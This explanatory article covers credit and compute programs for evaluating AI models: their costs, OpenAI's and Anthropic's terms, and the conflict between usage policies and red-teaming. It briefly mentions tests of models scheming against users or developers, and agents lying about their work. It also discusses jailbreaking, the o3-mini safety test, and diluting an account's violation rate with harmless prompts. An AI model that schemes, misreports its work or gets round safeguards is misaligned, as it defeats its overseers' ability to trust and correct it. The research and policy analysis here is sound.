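# Researcher credit and subsidized compute programs for evaluating AI models

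## What research credits are and what a model evaluation spends

Research credits are prepaid balances that AI developers and cloud companies give to researchers, who can spend them only on the giver's own models or machines. Governments offer similar support, called allocations, to researchers who apply to public programs. Successful applicants receive computing time or credits. Foundations give cash. Most of this support goes to scientists who want to use AI in their own field. A smaller share pays for testing the models themselves, which academics and nonprofits do so that the company selling a model is not the only source of test results.

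To evaluate a model, a researcher runs it on a set of tasks, usually several times each, and scores the results. A task can be an exam question, a bug in real software, or a request the model should refuse. Anthropic's guide *Demystifying evals for AI agents* calls each attempt at a task a trial and the procedure that scores it a grader. The model's score is often just the percentage of trials that succeeded.

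Most researchers use the model through an API, a paid interface that lets their programs send requests and receive answers. The developer charges by the token, a unit of text about the size of a short word or part of one, and charges more per token for the text the model writes than for the text it receives.

### The bill for one evaluation

The cost of an evaluation is then:

cost = tasks × repeats × (input tokens × input price + output tokens × output price) + cost of scoring

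The token counts are averages for one attempt at one task. *Evaluating Test-Time Scaling of General LLM Agents* (2026) uses the same sum of input and output tokens to price its experiments. It counts everything the model reads as input, including tool results and the model's own earlier messages when the software feeds them back. Output is everything the model writes, including text the researcher never sees. Many models reason at length before they answer, and OpenAI bills this hidden reasoning as output, according to its *Reasoning models* guide. An answer on the company's forum, under the title *How are reasoning tokens, cached tokens, input tokens, and output tokens counted*, gives the example of 3,000 tokens of reasoning and a 300-token reply, which are billed as about 3,300 output tokens.

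*CFAgentBench* (2026), which tests models on finance jobs in the construction industry, is a small example of how the formula works. It has forty tasks with five attempts at each, for a total of 200 runs. On one model, those runs used about 9.9 million input tokens and 0.3 million output tokens, or 49,500 and 1,500 per run. The whole set cost under $3 for each open-weight model (one whose parameters anyone can download) and would have cost about $35 to $57 on Anthropic's larger models. One pass through a bigger test can cost hundreds or thousands of dollars, as Shi, Sun and colleagues (2026) found in *EarlyEval* for software-repair tests.

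The ratio of input to output tokens varies considerably between tests. *Risky-Bench* (2026), which tests AI assistants for unsafe behavior, estimates 100 million input tokens and 50 million output tokens for each model, over roughly 1,000 runs. Anthropic charges five times as much for output as for input on Claude Mythos 5.1. At those prices, output would account for about 70% of the *Risky-Bench* bill and about 13% of the *CFAgentBench* bill.

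What drives up the input side is the agent. An agent is a model that software runs in a loop: the model reads the task and issues a command, such as opening a file, the software carries out the command and returns the result, and the model decides what to do next. Each turn is a fresh request. In the usual design the software therefore sends the entire history again every time. Ali, Novik and colleagues (2026), in *The Harness Effect*, write out what follows. Leaving aside some smaller terms, if the standing instructions take S tokens and each step adds m tokens to the history, a run of k steps reads

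input tokens = k × S + m × k(k − 1)/2

If the instructions take 2,000 tokens, each step adds 1,000, and the model rereads all the earlier text at every step, then it reads 2,000 tokens for a single question, 230,000 for a run of 20 steps, and 860,000 for a run of 40. Doubling the steps from 20 to 40 nearly quadruples the input.

Measured runs show the same thing on a larger scale. In *How Do AI Agents Spend Your Money?* (2026), Bai, Huang and colleagues ran eight models four times each on 500 software-repair problems. The agents used about 3,500 times as many tokens as a model answering a single coding question, and 1,200 times as many as a chat about code. The paper calls the growth in input exponential, but by the arithmetic above it is quadratic. In *Proof of Time* (2026), raising the cap on an agent's messages from 15 to 30 or 50 often increased its token use more than proportionally.

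Developers reduce this cost with caching, a discount on input that repeats the beginning of an earlier request. A cached token typically costs a tenth of the normal input price, and Anthropic charges less than that on its newest models. If 90% of an agent's input comes from the cache at a tenth of the price, the researcher pays 19% of the list price for input overall. Bai and colleagues found that input still dominated the cost even with caching. Ali and colleagues, who work for a company that sells agent software, recommend also condensing the history as the run proceeds. This can distort an evaluation, because a model that reads a condensed history may behave differently from the agent the evaluator meant to test.

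The formula is easier to apply after a run than before it. Bai and colleagues ran each problem four times, and the most expensive run cost on average about twice as much as the cheapest. In extreme cases, token use differed thirtyfold. They also asked the models to forecast their own token use. The forecasts correlated only weakly or moderately with the real figures (0.39 at best) and were systematically too low. An applicant for a fixed sum in credits therefore has to guess the cost or pay for a pilot first.

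Repeats multiply every term inside the formula except scoring, which usually rises with them too. They are hard to avoid because a single run per task can't show how consistently an agent succeeds. In Anthropic's example, an agent that succeeds on 75% of its attempts has about a 42% chance of succeeding three times in a row. Which number matters depends on what the evaluator wants to know, but estimating the second requires repeats. *AI evals are becoming the new compute bottleneck* (2026), an article on the Hugging Face website, cites a customer-service test on which performance fell from 60% on one run to 25% when the agent had to succeed consistently over eight. Eight runs cost eight times as much as one. Repeats also reduce only the noise that comes from the model. If the tasks are too few or too unusual to represent what is being measured, the evaluator needs more tasks, which multiplies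 the cost again.

Scoring a model's answers can cost more than running the test, or almost nothing if a program can check them, for instance by running the repaired software. Essays, plans and refusals have to be read. Human experts are slow and expensive, so evaluators often use a second model as the grader, which is also billed by the token, possibly at another developer's prices. The Hugging Face article gives figures for PaperBench, in which agents try to reproduce published machine-learning papers. Grading an attempt at one paper cost about a sixth as much as the attempt itself when a small model was the judge, and would have cost about twice as much as the attempt with a larger judge.

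The formula leaves out some spending. The International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science's *Automated Evaluation of Large Language Models* (2026), guidance from a group of government AI institutes, advises evaluators, as a rule of thumb, to develop their prompts and settings on 70 to 80% of the tasks and keep the other 20 to 30% untouched for the final result. An evaluator who follows this advice may well spend more on runs that never appear in the published score than on those that do. The formula also leaves out wages and, in some tests, the cost of the computers the agent works on.

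### Open-weight and closed models

Where a test can run depends on who holds the model. A model is essentially a very large file of numbers, called parameters, and the software that runs it. The developer of an open-weight model publishes the file, so anyone with suitable hardware can run it on their own machines, rented ones, or a public supercomputer. The developer of a closed model keeps the file, so every request has to go to machines that the developer controls or licenses. OpenAI, for example, also offers its models through Amazon Bedrock, a cloud service, and Amazon bills for that use. This gives researchers a second way to pay, but they still don't get the file.

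This limits which tests an evaluator can run as well as where. In *Expanding External Access to Frontier AI Models for Dangerous Capability Evaluations*, Charnock, Tlaie and colleagues (2026) distinguish black-box access, in which the evaluator sends queries and reads the outputs, from white-box access, in which the evaluator can also examine the model's internal workings and retrain it. Anyone who downloads an open-weight model has white-box access, while an ordinary customer of a closed model has roughly black-box access. Charnock and colleagues add that limits on the number of requests may keep that customer from collecting enough data for a statistically significant result, and that the commercial product's safety filters can hide what the underlying model is able to do. Checking an old result also requires the same model, and a developer can retire a closed model when its successor arrives,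 whereas a downloaded model remains available.

The International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science warns that evaluators who run a model themselves can end up testing a weaker version than the one the developer released. This can happen if they compress the parameters to save memory or make a mistake in the setup, and the overall score won't reveal the problem. Commercial hosts can introduce the same fault. The network recommends doing a small trial run and comparing the results with others' published scores.

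Open-weight models can't substitute for a particular closed model when that model is the subject of the question. If the public wants to know whether a company's newest closed model will help someone write malicious software, an evaluator has to query that model on terms the company sets.

### Four kinds of support

API credits from a developer pay only for requests to that developer's models, so they suit a study of one company's models. Comparing models from several companies requires credits from each company or other funding. A study of one model may also need extra credits or funding if it uses another company's model as the judge.

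Cloud credits are a balance with a company that rents out computers, such as Amazon, Google or Microsoft. They pay for machines, mainly GPUs, the chips that run and train AI models, so researchers can use them to test open-weight models. If the terms of the award allow it, the credits may also cover closed models that the cloud company resells, but not those it doesn't offer.

Time on a public supercomputer provides GPU-hours but no access to closed models, because their parameters aren't available to run there. Some public programs also give out commercial credits. Supercomputer time is well suited to large tests of open-weight models and to research on their internal workings. It can also cover model training, which API credits cannot. In *ResearchGym* (2026), for example, agents carry out machine-learning research and have to train models. The full test costs an estimated $300 or slightly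 more in API credits and another $360 in GPU time, so a researcher with only a developer's credits could pay for about half of it.

Cash, such as a foundation's grant, pays for any of these, as well as for human graders and salaries, and researchers can switch from one developer's model to another's halfway through a study. They do not have to ask the developer for money, but they still need its permission to use its models. Anthropic, for example, lists a price for Claude Mythos 5.1 but marks it "limited availability". Paying customers must also follow the developer's usage policy, the rules on what people may ask its models to do, which the developer enforces with warnings and account suspensions.

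### What makes an evaluation independent

*Who Can Evaluate AI Independently?* (Adan, Wiaterek and colleagues, 2026), a study of African evaluation projects and international joint tests, sets three conditions for independent evaluation. Evaluators must be free to choose their methods, interpret the results and publish them without undue influence from the developer or whoever supplies the computing. They must be able to run the tests and repeat them. They also need enough continuity to keep assessing models over time. The paper treats all three as necessary because a group may be free to publish but have insecure access to computing, or have plenty of computing but a contract that restricts its findings.

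A lack of money can weaken a group's independence even when no one appears to be influencing it. A developer who disputes a result will ask whether it holds up on a second run, and a group that cannot afford to repeat the test will struggle to defend its judgment.

The source of the support matters as well as the amount. Adan and colleagues count a foundation's grant as a resource under the evaluator's control, because the funder cannot take it back at will during the funded period. They count a provider's credits as only partly under the evaluator's control. That distinction seems right while the grant lasts, but afterwards the foundation can decline to renew it, so the evaluator's continuity is no more secure than it would have been with credits.

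This definition raises four questions about any support program. The first is who selects the recipients, since a developer that picks its own testers can favor some subjects over others without changing any results. The second is how much the recipients get, measured against the formula above with repeats included. The third is what conditions apply, such as limits on which models recipients may test, a deadline for spending the balance, or a right for the grantor to read the study before publication. The fourth is who can withdraw the support once the work has begun, and for what reasons. A company that supplies both the credits and the model can stop a study by ending the credits or by closing the account.

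## OpenAI's Researcher Access Program

OpenAI gives small grants of API credits to academics and nonprofits through its Researcher Access Program. OpenAI says the program supports research on how to deploy AI responsibly, how to reduce its risks and how it affects society, which can include testing OpenAI's own models. The program closed for a time and reopened in February 2025. OpenAI separately offers scientists free subscriptions through *ChatGPT for Academic Researchers*.

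### The terms of a grant

A researcher can apply for up to $1,000 in credits, which a single run of one of the larger agent tests can use up. The credits last 12 months and work on any public OpenAI model, but not unreleased ones.

Researchers can apply at any time, but OpenAI reviews applications only in March, June, September and December. According to the *Researcher Access Program FAQ*, successful applicants receive their credits about four to six weeks after the review ends. Someone who applies in early April therefore waits for the June review and probably gets the credits in late July or August. An evaluator who wants to test a new model in the week it comes out needs to have credits already.

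OpenAI does not extend the 12-month period, restore expired credits, or add to an existing grant. A researcher who runs out of credits halfway through a study has to submit a new application, which can describe the progress so far, and wait for the next quarterly review. Researchers who move to another university can't take their balance with them and have to apply again from the new one. Most of these limits apply to OpenAI credits in general, which are non-transferable and expire after a year under the *Service Credit Terms* unless OpenAI specifies otherwise.

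OpenAI's credits have a stated term of 12 months. In *After the Award*, Lavinda (2026) coded the public terms of ten programs that give academics access to AI and found that six stated no duration. Lavinda's main concern is what happens after an award, because a university may require its staff to get approval even for free AI tools. In the one case the paper traces, a professor asked for permission to use a different free offer and had received no substantive answer 18 days later. A similar delay after OpenAI issues the credits would use up part of the 12 months.

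The credits do not raise a researcher's rate limits, which cap how much an account can send to the API in a given period. A low limit can slow down an evaluation with thousands of runs even when plenty of credit remains. Researchers have to request a higher limit separately, and those on the free tier must first register a payment card. OpenAI places a temporary $5 hold on the card but still charges usage to the credits.

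### Who gets the credits

Applicants must belong to a university, another research organization, or a nonprofit that wants the credits for research rather than day-to-day operations. They must also be in a country where OpenAI offers its API. The affiliation requirement excludes people who test models independently.

OpenAI judges whether a proposal is relevant and fits the program's objectives and research priorities. It also checks that the applicant and the institution are legitimate, to prevent fraud. It encourages early-stage researchers to apply and says it is especially interested in those with limited financial and institutional resources. It doesn't explain how it weighs that preference against the quality of the proposal, or who reviews proposals.

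On the current form, applicants describe their research question and how they plan to use OpenAI's products. An earlier form, *Researcher Access Program Application*, also had fields for a timeline, a budget and past research, and on it OpenAI said it would reply only to the applicants it selected. OpenAI now emails every applicant after the review.

OpenAI's program pages give no figures for applicants, awards or the total value of the credits. Lavinda also found no measure of success in the program's public terms. The total could be quite small, since a thousand full grants would come to $1 million at list prices. Without a list of recipients, outsiders can't check whether the credits reach poorly funded researchers, or whether OpenAI turns down projects that might embarrass it. They can see only the awards that recipients acknowledge in their papers, such as those for the three African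 language benchmarks that Adan and colleagues link to the program.

### The research areas

OpenAI considers fit with its priorities when selecting applications, and it has published three different lists of those priorities. One is on the website that takes the applications, another is on the *Researcher Access Program application* page of OpenAI's own site, and the third is in its *Sharing & publication policy*.

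| Research area | Application website | Page on OpenAI's site | Sharing and publication policy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Alignment (whether a model's objectives match people's) | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Fairness and representation | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Misuse potential | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Societal impact | Yes | Yes | No |
| Interpretability (how a model works inside) | Yes | No | Yes |
| Robustness (whether small changes to a prompt alter the result) | Yes | No | Yes |
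| Interdisciplinary research | Yes | No | Yes |
| Model exploration | No | No | Yes |
| Human-AI interaction | No | Yes | No |
| Economic impacts | No | Yes | No |
| Generalization and transfer learning | No | Yes | No |
| Multimodal measurements (images, audio and video) | No | Yes | No |

Only alignment, fairness and misuse appear on all three lists. The list in the sharing policy is probably the oldest. It is nearly identical to the one in an earlier copy of the policy, and both versions include a sample acknowledgment for text written with GPT-3, a model from 2020. The page on OpenAI's own site drops robustness and interpretability, which are central to evaluation, and adds questions closer to product design and economics, such as which interfaces make AI more intuitive to use and how researchers can use models to scale up economic research. The second of these questions is about using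 models rather than testing them.

Most of the questions suit a small API grant, because a researcher can study them by sending a model many prompts and measuring the answers. Interpretability fits poorly, since the question on the application website is how the models work "mechanistically", which a recipient with black-box access can study only indirectly.

None of the lists includes agents, although much of the cost and difficulty of evaluation now comes from them. They also leave out comparing OpenAI's models with other companies' and checking the safety results that OpenAI publishes about its own models. Tests of whether a model can help someone build a weapon or break into a computer would have to go under misuse. OpenAI says that the questions are illustrative and that researchers may propose their own directions, but an applicant whose topic isn't listed has to persuade OpenAI that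 it belongs among the priorities.

### The usage policy still applies

Grant recipients must still follow OpenAI's usage policy. OpenAI's *Usage policies* (2026), which took effect on November 20, prohibits "unsolicited safety testing" and "circumventing our safeguards". Yet the program invites research on misuse, including red-teaming, which means deliberately trying to make a model misbehave to find its weaknesses.

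The policy doesn't define "unsolicited". A researcher whose red-teaming proposal OpenAI has funded could reasonably argue that OpenAI solicited the tests. That argument is weaker for the ban on circumventing safeguards, which doesn't include the word "unsolicited". Red-teamers routinely write jailbreaks, prompts meant to get around a model's refusals, which on any ordinary reading are attempts to circumvent safeguards. OpenAI tells grant holders that the usage policy still applies to them, and it doesn't say that an award counts as permission.

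The same policy allows model evaluation and benchmarking within its limits, so a researcher who measures accuracy or bias with ordinary prompts is unlikely to violate it. OpenAI may also grant "case-by-case exceptions" to specific partners. An exception covers only the approved partner, use and conditions, and may require written terms. An exception looks like the safest route for anyone planning jailbreaks, but OpenAI doesn't mention exceptions in the program's description or FAQ.

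Customers also may not use OpenAI's models or their outputs to help train a model meant as a substitute for OpenAI's, or supply outputs for that purpose. OpenAI states that this includes outputs from evaluations. Evaluators often publish transcripts so that others can check their scoring, and a third party could train on them. Publishing transcripts for this reason probably doesn't count as supplying them for training, but the policy doesn't address the case.

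The program's FAQ has an entry for researchers who think OpenAI banned their account because of their research, so the company evidently expects this to happen. They can appeal through the help center if they believe the decision was a mistake. OpenAI gives no deadline there for deciding an appeal and doesn't offer to pause the 12-month grant period in the meantime, so a researcher could lose a good part of it even if the appeal succeeds.

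### What recipients may publish

OpenAI tells applicants to read its sharing and publication policy before they apply. In it, OpenAI writes that it welcomes publications about the API because the wider world should be able to evaluate its research and products, particularly to understand weaknesses, safety problems and bias. It may want to highlight some publications, and for others, "such as publications that pertain to security or misuse", it may want to take "appropriate actions to protect our users". It asks researchers who notice a safety or security issue to report it immediately through its vulnerability disclosure program.

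The policy doesn't give OpenAI a right to read a study and ask for changes before publication. Researchers don't have to send a draft, wait for approval or delay publication while OpenAI fixes a problem. Even for security issues, OpenAI only requests a report.

The phrase "appropriate actions" is ambiguous. It most naturally means that OpenAI will fix whatever the paper exposes or block other people from copying the method, but it is broad enough to include suspending the researcher's account, and nothing in the policy excludes that. As OpenAI words it, the action is prompted by a publication about security or misuse, whether or not the researcher broke a rule. A researcher who has found a serious way to misuse the API therefore can't tell from this text what OpenAI will do after the paper comes out.

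An older copy of OpenAI's *Sharing & Publication Policy* invited researchers to email questions about publications or give advance notice of one, though this was "not required". The current version omits that sentence. It doesn't make notice compulsory, so the practical change may be small, but researchers no longer have explicit assurance that notice is optional.

The rules on social media are stricter than those on research. People who post a model's outputs there must review each one first and may not share content that violates OpenAI's content policy or might offend others. A red-teamer could publish a harmful answer in a paper without breaking any specific rule in the research section, but break the social media rule by posting a screenshot of it. OpenAI probably didn't intend this. Parts of the policy are plainly old, such as the statement that users are dealing with a "raw model"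 whose biased or negative responses OpenAI doesn't filter.

The policy may well be binding, because OpenAI's *Business Terms* make it part of the contract with customers. However, the newest usage policy refers to a "Services Agreement", which may have replaced those terms. In March 2026, OpenAI also opened a Safety Bug Bounty for abuse and safety risks that don't qualify as security vulnerabilities, giving researchers a second place to report misuse findings.

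OpenAI's rules on what researchers may publish are public, and the program's description directs applicants to them. Adan and colleagues, who examined the access programs behind twelve African evaluation projects, are therefore wrong to include OpenAI in their conclusion that none of the commercial programs publishes such rules. They also list the duration of OpenAI's grants as undisclosed, although the description gives it as 12 months. They consulted the programs' documents in December 2025, and OpenAI may have edited the description since then, but the notice at the top of it dates from February 2025. A narrower version of their criticism holds, because OpenAI's rules are too vague to help with misuse research, where researchers most need to know the consequences of publishing.

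### Early access to unreleased models

Separately from its credit program, OpenAI invited safety researchers in December 2024 to apply for access to its next models, o3 and o3-mini, before their release. *Early access for safety testing* suggested that researchers build new evaluations or develop controlled demonstrations of how the models could cause serious harm. Its examples included tests of whether agents can do AI research as well as human experts, whether models scheme against their users or developers, and whether agents will carry out harmful tasks. These topics are much closer to current safety evaluation than the areas the credit program lists. OpenAI also stressed that the work would not replace its formal safety testing.

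Applications were open for about three weeks over the winter holidays and closed on January 10, 2025. VentureBeat's *OpenAI confirms new frontier models o3 and o3-mini* reported that OpenAI asked applicants for their research focus, past experience, published papers and code. That probably favored established researchers, whereas OpenAI states a preference for early-stage researchers in its credit program.

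OpenAI's *Early Access Terms* (2024) applied in addition to the ordinary business terms and were stricter. Researchers could use the models only for safety research and could not share their access. OpenAI could read their prompts and the models' answers to enforce the terms, and could end access without notice. Researchers could not train any model on the outputs, whereas the current usage policy forbids this only for models meant to compete with OpenAI's. Feedback was optional, but OpenAI could use it without restriction. The terms specify no credit amount and contain no clause on publication, though the sharing and publication policy presumably applied because the business terms did.

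*Early External Safety Testing of OpenAI's o3-mini* (Arrieta, Ugarte and colleagues, 2025) describes how researchers with this access at two Spanish universities, Mondragon and Seville, tested a pre-release version of the model between January 21 and 29. They used ASTRAL, a tool they had built, to write 10,080 prompts that a safe model should refuse or handle carefully. The prompts covered 14 categories, such as terrorism, self-harm and privacy violations, and varied in writing style and method of persuasion. A second model then graded the answers, and the researchers read the ones it marked as unsafe or uncertain.

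Arrieta and colleagues confirmed 87 unsafe answers from o3-mini. But OpenAI's API had rejected 4,491 of the prompts, about 45%, as policy violations, apparently before they reached the model. The researchers could not switch this filter off, and they counted the rejected prompts as safe. The unsafe answers come to 0.9% of all the prompts and 1.6% of those that got past the filter. The filter also makes it hard to compare o3-mini with older models. On the first 3,780 prompts, the researchers confirmed 32 unsafe answers, compared with 215 they had found with GPT-4o, and they suggest that the filter may account for part of the improvement. They did not know whether OpenAI would keep the filter for the public release, and recommended running the rejected prompts again if OpenAI removed it.

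OpenAI chose this team to look for unsafe behavior, then blocked almost half of its tests. The result is still useful as a measurement of the whole product, but it is less informative about the model, which early access was supposed to let researchers study. The team seems to have been free to publish as it chose. It posted the paper on January 29, the day the tests ended and before the model was released.

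OpenAI doesn't appear to have repeated the open invitation. Its closest later program, described in OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments* (November 2026), places staff from Apollo Research, Goodfire, METR and Transluce inside the company. According to NPR's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026), they will have access to some internal models and training processes, which is more than the researchers of January 2025 got. But all four are specialist organizations that OpenAI selected. University teams no longer have a public form for requesting to test an OpenAI model before its release, and the credits they can apply for work only after the model is out.

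## Anthropic's research credits and the larger offers to scientists

Anthropic, the developer of the Claude models, runs two credit programs for outside researchers. Its External Researcher Access Program supports work on AI safety and alignment, much as OpenAI's Researcher Access Program does. AI for Science supports researchers who want to use Claude in their own fields. Its maximum grant has been 20 to 50 times that of OpenAI's program. During 2026, OpenAI, Anthropic and the Chinese developer Moonshot also made new offers to scientists, some to tens of thousands of people at once.

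### The External Researcher Access Program

Anthropic has let some outside researchers use Claude since 2022. The model was not yet on sale then, so researchers needed permission more than money. Anthropic's *Prioritising research on risks posed by AI* describes this as access "in select cases" for people who study safety and the effects of AI on society.

By 2024, alignment researchers could apply to Anthropic for research credits by email. Anthropic asked for their institution and role, two or three sentences about their research plan, links to their most relevant alignment research, and any LinkedIn, GitHub and Google Scholar profiles. It promised to reply within a few business days, far sooner than OpenAI, which reviewed applications quarterly. Two or three sentences are too short to describe a method or a budget, so Anthropic must have relied mostly on the applicant's record, and a newcomer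 to alignment would have had little research to link to.

Anthropic had replaced the email with a form by 2025, and its *API FAQ* still listed the program in late October 2026. The program gives free API credits for safety and alignment research. Like AI for Science, it doesn't give access to unreleased or experimental models or exempt participants from Anthropic's usage policy.

Anthropic doesn't appear to publish the size of its grants, so applicants have to guess whether a $500 or a $20,000 request is more realistic. Outsiders also can't compare the program with OpenAI's.

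### AI for Science

Anthropic is more open about AI for Science, which it launched in May 2025 with a focus on biology and the life sciences. Its terms originally offered up to $20,000 in total API credits, to be spent within six months, though The Decoder's *Anthropic launches "AI for Science" grant program* reported $20,000 per month. The Decoder also reported that Anthropic excludes applicants from some countries, including China, Russia and Iran.

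Anthropic reviews applications on the first Monday of each month, so applicants wait at most five weeks for a review. It says it receives too many applications to reply to the unsuccessful ones. An applicant who hears nothing therefore can't tell a rejection from a delay, or find out whether the topic was the problem.

Anthropic publishes four criteria:

- Scientific merit, which it judges by the team's credentials in their subject and with AI, and by whether they belong to a research institution.
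- Potential impact, meaning a contribution to foundational research or a clear way to scale up an application.
- Technical feasibility, which it defines as the "value of our model as applied to your use case".
- Biosecurity screening, to make sure the research could not enable harmful applications.

These criteria suit scientists better than evaluators. A proposal to show that Claude is unreliable at some task would probably score poorly on technical feasibility, because its premise is that the model may have little value there. The biosecurity screening makes sense for a program that funds biologists, but it would presumably also stop an evaluator who wanted to test whether Claude helps people make a pathogen more dangerous.

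Anthropic expanded the program several times in the summer of 2026. In July, it announced a call for projects on rare diseases, saying that grantees do better work when several of them study related questions and share tips. DIGIT, a technology news site, reported another call for up to 50 projects, each with up to $30,000 in credits. On August 27, Anthropic set the maximum at $50,000 per project, invited applications from more fields and opened the program to any researcher. Anthropic didn't say in the announcement whether recipients still have to spend the credits within six months.

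Biology and chemistry researchers who receive the larger grants can use only Anthropic's Opus-class models, because its stronger Fable models block professional questions about biology and drug development. An evaluator with $50,000 in credits could therefore measure how well Fable's block works, but not the underlying model's ability to answer the blocked questions. Anthropic is working with the US government on separate access to its Mythos-class models for life scientists, and has enrolled the first participants.

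### No exemption for red-teamers

Anthropic's terms for AI for Science include a question from a researcher who does red-teaming or jailbreaking, asking how to make sure Anthropic won't flag the account. Anthropic replies that this research is crucial for AI safety, but that participants are not exempt from the usage policy. Its Trust and Safety team will act whenever an organization's prompts reach its "violation rate thresholds". This is at least clearer than OpenAI's position, which doesn't tell grant recipients whether an award counts as permission.

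Anthropic doesn't give the thresholds in these terms or define the rate. If the rate is the share of prompts that break the rules, it penalizes red-teamers for being thorough. An ordinary customer might send one bad prompt in a thousand, but in a jailbreak study nearly every prompt is an attempt to get a forbidden answer. In the o3-mini study by Arrieta and colleagues, OpenAI's filter rejected about 45% of the prompts. If Anthropic's systems flagged a similar share, the researcher's account would look worse than almost any real abuser's. The researcher could lower the rate by adding thousands of harmless prompts, but would have to pay for them out of the grant, and Anthropic might reasonably see this as evasion.

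The rule also applies to a whole organization's account. Anthropic recommends that research programs with many members set up one account and share the credits among them. In a lab that follows this advice, red-teamers' prompts come from the same account as everyone else's, so the whole group could lose access because of one student's jailbreak study. An earlier version of Anthropic's *Usage Policy* listed the possible penalties as slowing down, suspending or ending a customer's access. Any of the three could stop an evaluation, and a suspended researcher couldn't buy more credits to finish it.

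Anthropic's stated reason is that it needs to keep the program sustainable. It calls AI for Science a free, high-volume program when it explains why it can't offer unreleased models. It doesn't elaborate, but exempting red-teamers would probably require staff to check who each one is, agree with them on what they may send, and monitor whether they keep to it. People who wanted to misuse Claude could also steal an exempt account or apply for one under false pretenses.

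Anthropic already bears some of these costs. It reviews every application and screens the research for biosecurity risks. Its current *Usage Policy* also mentions verification programs for cybersecurity and the life sciences that adjust safeguards for approved users. The Cyber Verification Program has a tier called Red Team Access, where red-teaming means using Claude in authorized attacks on computer systems. This could help an evaluator measure Claude's hacking ability with fewer refusals, but it doesn't cover attacks on Claude's own safeguards, and the usage policy still applies in full. The program nonetheless shows that Anthropic can vet users individually when it considers the work worth the cost.

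The main objection is that normal enforcement deters the tests most likely to find faults. *A Safe Harbor for AI Evaluation and Red Teaming* (Longpre et al., 2024) argues that companies' terms and enforcement discourage good-faith safety research because some researchers fear losing their accounts or facing legal action. It also argues that researcher access programs are an inadequate substitute for independent access, and proposes a safe harbor, a promise not to punish testers who follow set rules. A policy brief on the study from Stanford's institute for human-centered AI (HAI) says researchers have to choose between waiting for unresponsive access programs and risking their accounts.

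The study examined Claude 2 in early 2024. It documented company policies and researchers' fears but did not measure how many projects they abandoned. Anthropic has, however, kept the rule that causes the fear. The objection is strongest for tests of safeguards, which an evaluator can hardly carry out without sending prompts that break the policy. It is weaker for other kinds of evaluation, because prompts that nobody would flag can reveal wrong answers, biased advice or an agent that lies about its work.

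Anthropic also has a public form for reporting universal jailbreaks, which work on many different requests, so it wants to hear about the most serious findings even though grant recipients look for them at their own risk.

Neither credit program covers unreleased models. Anthropic reserves those for "a very limited number of pre-deployment testing partnerships" and doesn't name the partners in its program terms. Elsewhere, it lists two government bodies, the UK AI Security Institute and the US Center for AI Standards and Innovation, and the nonprofit METR among the organizations that have evaluated its models. Moonshot, by contrast, promises recipients of its science credits early access to new models.

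### The 2026 offers to scientists

OpenAI launched ChatGPT for Academic Researchers on July 29, 2026. It planned to start with 10,000 researchers and reach 100,000 through 2027. OpenAI limited the first round to universities with high research activity, and each successful applicant could invite four collaborators. Axios' *OpenAI offers 100,000 academics free ChatGPT access* (2026) reported that a place was roughly equivalent to ChatGPT Pro, OpenAI's $200-a-month subscription.

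By August 10, OpenAI had received more than 13,000 applications for up to 65,000 places, including collaborators, which was far more than it had planned for. According to an update to OpenAI's *Accelerating scientific discovery with ChatGPT for Academic Researchers* (2026), the company moved new applicants to a waitlist and held a lottery among the eligible ones for the first 10,000 places. If every applicant was eligible and wanted all five places, about 15% won.

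In November, OpenAI doubled its target to 200,000 researchers and made each award smaller. OpenAI's *Broadening access to AI for scientists* announced 50,000 new grants on a first-come, first-served basis, with applications opening on November 23. Each grant covers the recipient and up to two collaborators, for a maximum of 150,000 people. They get ChatGPT Plus, a cheaper plan than Pro, for up to 12 months. Recipients must be faculty or postdoctoral researchers who have published in the natural sciences, mathematics, engineering or computer science in the past three years. Collaborators must also come from academic institutions. Most academics who study AI in law or the social sciences could therefore join only as collaborators, and people who test models at nonprofits outside academia can't join at all.

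Anthropic's Claude Team plan for scientists began on August 27 with 10,000 places. A lab leader at a university or nonprofit research institute can sign up for 1 to 25 seats. For the first 12 months, standard seats are free instead of the normal $20 a month, and premium seats cost $15 a month instead of $100.

Moonshot's Kimi for Science is closer to AI for Science than to these subscriptions. It offers up to $20,000 in API credits for Moonshot's Kimi models, which Kimi's website equates to about 7 billion tokens, or just under $3 per million on average. The program is for researchers in the natural sciences, engineering and related fields, and its first deadline is December 8, 2026. Moonshot sets each award based on the project's needs and Moonshot's review of the application. Kowalski (2026), in *Kimi for Science opens applications for up to $20,000 in API credits*, reports that applicants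 must name institutional contacts and explain how they will verify their results.

An evaluator depends less on Moonshot's goodwill than on OpenAI's or Anthropic's. Franzen (2026) reported in *Moonshot's Kimi K3.1 Pro flirts with open weights leadership* that the company planned to publish the parameters of its strongest model on November 4. Once they are public, a researcher who loses a Kimi account can run the same model elsewhere. The model has 3 trillion parameters, too many for most university labs to run on their own machines, but the labs could rent time from another company that hosts it.

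| Offer | What recipients get | How the company chooses them |
|---|---|---|
| AI for Science (Anthropic) | Up to $50,000 in credits per project | Merit |
| Kimi for Science (Moonshot) | Up to $20,000 in API credits | Merit and need |
| ChatGPT for Academic Researchers, summer 2026 | Up to five places, each similar to a $200-a-month plan | Lottery among eligible applicants |
| ChatGPT for Academic Researchers, November 2026 | Three ChatGPT Plus places | Order of arrival, if eligible |
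| Claude Team plan for scientists (Anthropic) | 1 to 25 free or discounted seats | Order of arrival, if eligible |

### Merit, luck, speed and intermediaries

Selecting projects by merit lets a company give more to those that need more, which matters because evaluation costs vary so much. It also gives the company the most influence over what researchers study. Anthropic and Moonshot each decide what counts as a good use of their own models, and a critic whose application is rejected can't prove that the criticism was the reason.

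A lottery removes most of that influence. OpenAI decided who was eligible but drew the winners at random, so it couldn't favor admirers over critics among eligible applicants. The drawback is that every winner gets the same award, whatever their project costs. A lottery works for subscriptions and would work for small API grants, but it would be wasteful for an evaluation budget of $50,000.

Accepting applicants in order of arrival also prevents a company from picking favorites, but it gives an advantage to people who hear about the offer early and can act at once. Some academics, like the professor in Lavinda's study, need their university's permission first and could easily miss a round like OpenAI's.

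Anthropic has also started to work through other organizations. Its *AI for Science expands to foundations and research institutions* (2026) presents 20 partners, including science funders, scientific societies and research institutions. Anthropic chooses the partners, but where a partner chooses the recipients, the partner judges the science and probably knows the field better than Anthropic does. This arrangement would help evaluators only if a partner wanted to fund model testing, and a foundation that exists to support physics or medicine has little reason to.

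### Testing a model through a subscription

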